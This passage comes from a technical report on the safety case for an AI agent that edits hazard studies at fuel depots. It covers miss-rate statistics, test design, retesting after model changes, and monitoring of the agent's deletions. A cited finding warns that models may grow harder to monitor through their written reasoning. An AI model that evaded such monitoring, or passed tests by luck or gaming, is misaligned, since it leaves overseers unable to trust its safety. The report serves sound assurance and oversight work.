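| Nobody treats a lack of proposals as proof of completeness | An audit confirms that the company has kept all its other checks | Managers may cancel a second analysis because the agent found nothing |

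The second objection is the hardest to answer, because people can think less carefully without any change in hours or row counts. The company could test this by telling half its teams that an agent will check their work and the other half that it won't. If both groups find about the same share of known hazards, the objection is much weaker.

The company should withdraw the agent if any of the following happens (the figures are examples):

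- The engineers' hours per tank fall more than 10% below the level before the agent.
- Software finds that a row has changed.
- Engineers accept fewer than one in 20 proposals at five depots in a row.
- The supplier changes the model and the company has not repeated its checks.
- A near miss has a cause that engineers used to list but left out after the agent arrived.

A few dozen test cases may be enough for this use. They should also show that the agent sometimes finds a real scenario, because otherwise using it wastes time.

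### An agent that can remove scenarios or lower ratings

Suppose the company also lets the agent delete scenarios it considers impossible or duplicated, and lower ratings it considers too high. A mistake can then leave a tank with too little protection, so the safety case needs a limit on how often this happens.

The overfill example shows how strict that limit has to be. Without a cut-off, the tank causes 0.001 deaths a year. With the right one, it causes 0.000005, which is the target. If the agent wrongly deletes the scenario with probability q, and no other scenario leads the company to install a cut-off, the expected number of deaths per year is:

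(1 − q) × 0.000005 + q × 0.001

If the agent instead lowers the required risk reduction factor from 200 to 20, this formula uses 0.00005 in place of 0.001. The table gives the results as multiples of the target.

| Chance of the mistake | Scenario deleted | Factor lowered from 200 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.01 |

A limit of 1% might therefore be acceptable for this kind of rating mistake, but deletions need a limit of 0.1% or lower. These are averages over many tanks, and a single tank whose scenario the agent has deleted is at 200 times the target, which is a good reason to be stricter.

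Having an engineer approve each deletion helps. This review is easier than looking for omissions because software can show the deleted scenario with a line through it. If reviewers stop 80% of wrong deletions, an agent's rate of wrong deletions falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the expected number of deaths is 1.4 times the target. The company would have to measure the reviewers' success rate on the agent's real mistakes, since those may look more convincing than planted ones.

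The safety case for this use needs all the evidence in the earlier table, plus a measured rate of wrong deletions and wrong reductions, proof that the test cases resemble the company's depots, and a measured rate at which reviewers catch mistakes. The agent must record every deletion with a reason, so that engineers can reverse it. The company can reduce these requirements by narrowing the agent's permission, for example to scenarios that its engineers have already rated as unable to injure anyone.

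### What a test without misses shows

In a test of deletions, a trial is one real, serious scenario that the agent could delete, and a miss is a wrong deletion. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Three hundred trials without a miss support an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 runs without a failure support a limit of 5%. At 95% confidence, the same limit requires 59 runs.

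Every miss makes the test longer.

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Trials for a 1% limit | Trials for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 630 | 6,300 |

If a developer keeps revising and retesting an agent, a version may eventually pass by luck. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% has about a one in 20 chance of passing a 300-trial test that allows no misses. If the developer makes 20 small changes that do not improve the agent, and tests each version on new cases, the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%. The safety case should therefore report every attempt.

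After a miss and a repair, assessors can keep the miss in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing, which is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite work by Littlewood and Wright on this rule in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### Why 300 cases can be worth far fewer

Cases from the same depot share drawings, so their results tend to be correlated. Suppose the 300 cases come from 30 depots, with ten from each, and the correlation between results at the same depot is 0.5. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

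300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 55, or about 5.5%, instead of 1%. In the extreme case, the tester copies one scenario 300 times and the agent gets either all the copies right or all of them wrong. An agent with a miss rate of 1% would pass that test 99% of the time, and 3,000 copies would be no harder to pass.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how a small doubt about whether test results are independent affects confidence in software. Their example uses a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where a protection system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that an assessor sees a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. In the worst case consistent with that belief, confidence that the software meets the target rises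 at first as it passes more tests, then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes can also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checker misses failures. Although this is only the worst case, it shows why adding more of the same cases can stop being useful.

Unrepresentative plants are a separate problem. Suppose the agent misses 0.1% of serious scenarios at modern depots with clean digital drawings and 10% at old depots with scanned ones. If all 300 trials come from modern depots, the agent will probably pass without a miss. But if a third of the company's depots are old, the true miss rate is:

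2/3 × 0.1% + 1/3 × 10% = 3.4%

More trials at modern depots would tighten the bound without making it correct. Zhao's *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives a similar example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

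Difficult cases may also be rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small subset of inputs caused most language model failures, and a random sample can easily miss all of these inputs. A tester can deliberately include more old depots and then weight the results by how common such depots are. A claim about old depots alone needs about 300 failure-free trials at old depots.

### The limits of testing

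Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out these limits for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

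They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 16 days. An agent for hazard studies fits this exception, since it may handle only a few hundred scenarios a year and a computer can run thousands of trials overnight.

But somebody has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that this can take much longer than running the program. If two engineers each spend half an hour on a trial, 3,000 trials take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one engineer's work. Few companies also have enough different depots to supply 3,000 independent cases.

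The judges who check the agent's answers can also be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible, so doubts about how the answers are checked now matter more. If the judges overlook half of the wrong deletions, 300 trials with none recorded support an upper limit of only 2% on their true rate.

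Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another reason for modesty. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

An agent that has worked without a mistake for some period has a one-half chance of doing so for another period of the same length. An agent that has made 300 correct decisions therefore has only about an even chance of getting the next 300 right. A supplier's record with other customers also adds less than one might expect. After n successes in n similar projects, the estimated chance of success in the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and only if the eleventh company resembles the others.

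Littlewood and Strigini hold in their 2011 article that the limit discussed in the 1993 paper depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. They reject the reading of some later writers, who took the paper to set a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

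### Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

Bayesian methods can partly overcome these limits. Before the test, an assessor states how likely different miss rates are, then updates these beliefs with the results. But an optimistic starting belief can determine the conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a conservative version, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

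Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the agent's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the company wants to show that it is at most 1%. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly 0.1% with probability 0.9 and just above 1% with probability 0.1. After n clean trials, the company's confidence is:

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

If earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence, the company reaches 95% after 83 trials instead of 300. If it justifies only 50%, the company needs 326 trials and saves nothing. The method therefore saves trials when the earlier evidence is good, such as results from a very similar version of the agent, but the company has to defend the 90% as carefully as the test itself.

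Conservative methods often require more testing. Salako and Muhammad required a 99% chance that a program would handle its next 46 demands without failure. If every possible failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the program needs 4,602 failure-free tests. If the assessor instead divides that belief into three broad ranges and assumes the worst within each, the number rises to 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320, respectively. For some choices of ranges, no number of successes can make up for a single failure.

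### Which evidence counts most

For an agent that can delete scenarios, a reasonable ranking is as follows, with the strongest evidence first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the company's own types of plant | A miss rate, including for rare hazards that testers plant | Few independent plants, expensive marking |
| Parallel running beside human teams | Whether the trial results hold in real projects | Slow, and the team can be wrong too |
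| Field records | Common mistakes, and whether people follow the procedure | Rare misses stay hidden |
| General benchmarks | Which models are worth testing | Other plants and other tasks |
| The agent's own explanations | Where a reviewer should look first | A wrong explanation can be convincing |

In parallel running, the agent works on a current project and records which scenarios it would delete, but nobody acts on its answers. The engineers make their own decisions without seeing the agent's. An independent engineer then examines every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the team may both have chosen to delete a real scenario. Because the project is current, the inputs are as realistic as they can be, and the answers are not in any model's training data.

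Parallel running accumulates trials slowly, however. A company that studies 12 depots a year, each with ten serious scenarios, collects 120 trials a year. If the agent misses none of them, the trials support an upper limit on its miss rate of 2.5% at best, and a higher one if results within a depot are correlated. Parallel running is therefore more useful for checking whether the larger trials were realistic than for replacing them. Its cases are worth storing because a later version of the agent can work through all of them in a day.

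Benchmarks usually serve a different purpose from acceptance tests. Zhao compares benchmarks to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance tests to a driving test, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. Finding many faults does not show how often a system fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

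Field records are useful only if they include the number of decisions the agent made as well as its mistakes. Three known wrong deletions give a known error rate of 3% in 100 decisions, but 0.03% in 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident stories to classify causes but doesn't calculate rates from them, because such stories seldom include how much work the system did.

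An agent's explanation can help a reviewer find the right drawing, but the evidence for the agent's judgement is the drawing itself. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

An agent's stated confidence needs its own test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how often an agent reports higher confidence on a task it gets right than on one it gets wrong. This measure requires some wrong answers, so a test the agent completes without error cannot show whether it would report lower confidence when wrong. SafeTRANS lists confidence measures for such tools as an open question.

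### What to retest after a change

Pan and colleagues write that evidence for an AI system expires when its model, documents or tools change. They recommend recording each change and retesting the parts it affects. Even a small change can matter, as in an experiment Zhao cites where the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

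| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat before the agent may delete again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Any of the test results | The whole test, with some depots new to the developers |
| The company edits the prompt or settings | Decisions that the edit did not target | All stored cases, plus a new sample |
| Documents arrive in a new format, or the search method changes | The agent's reading of the plant | Trials with planted faults in the documents |
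| The company adds a new type of plant | Nothing has been shown for that type | A separate set of trials |
| A known type of plant gets new equipment | The old hazard study | The study, but not the agent's test |
| Reviewers get less time | The share of mistakes they catch | The test of the reviewers |
| The markers or marking rules change | The comparison with earlier results | The marking of a sample of old answers |

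An agent also needs new evidence after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn in their 1993 paper that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failure gives confidence that it did not. A company might add the instruction "never delete a scenario involving operator error" after the agent wrongly deletes one. The agent could then start deleting rows in which the operator appears only as a safeguard, and retesting only the original failed case would not reveal this.

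The company should reserve some depots for testing replacement models, since developers may have seen the stored cases. If an agent can only add scenarios, the company needs much less evidence after an update. It can check that the engineers' rows are still locked and that the agent's proposals for a few depots are still worth reading.

The coding agent's safety case instead includes three months of updates in its main claim. This avoids a new safety case for every small change, but the evidence then has to cover versions that do not exist yet. For a hazard agent with permission to delete, a claim about one fixed version is easier to defend.

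### Monitoring when misses stay hidden

A company cannot wait to learn from accidents that its agent has deleted the wrong scenarios. Suppose ten tanks have no cut-off because of such mistakes, and each causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year. Together they cause 0.01 deaths a year, so the chance of 20 years without a death is 82%, and such a record would be weak evidence that the deletions were right.

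Less serious events appear sooner. In the tank example, each tank overfills 0.1 times a year, so ten tanks would have about one overflow a year. The company should therefore investigate overflows, sticking gauges and wrongly routed deliveries even if nobody is hurt, and compare their causes with the register of deleted scenarios. These investigations are less likely to reveal rarer causes. If a deleted cause would overfill each tank only once in 1,000 years, ten tanks would again have an 82% chance of 20 years without an overflow from that cause.

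Checks on current work give faster feedback. If an engineer re-examines 25 randomly chosen deletions every month and finds no errors in a year, those 300 checks support the conclusion that fewer than 1% of the deletions are wrong, provided that the engineer would have noticed any errors. The share of serious scenarios that the agent deletes can differ from this error rate. If 10 of 1,000 deletions are wrong and the studies contained 500 serious scenarios, the error rate is 1%, but the agent has deleted 2% of the serious scenarios.

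A colleague can measure the second figure by secretly adding known serious scenarios to current studies and counting how many the agent tries to delete. Software has to mark the added scenarios invisibly and remove them before anyone orders equipment.

If a near miss, an audit or a planted scenario reveals that the agent wrongly deleted a scenario, the company should suspend the agent's permission to delete, restore the scenario and search the register for others deleted for the same reason. Meanwhile, the company can still use the agent to propose scenarios, which the first safety case covers.
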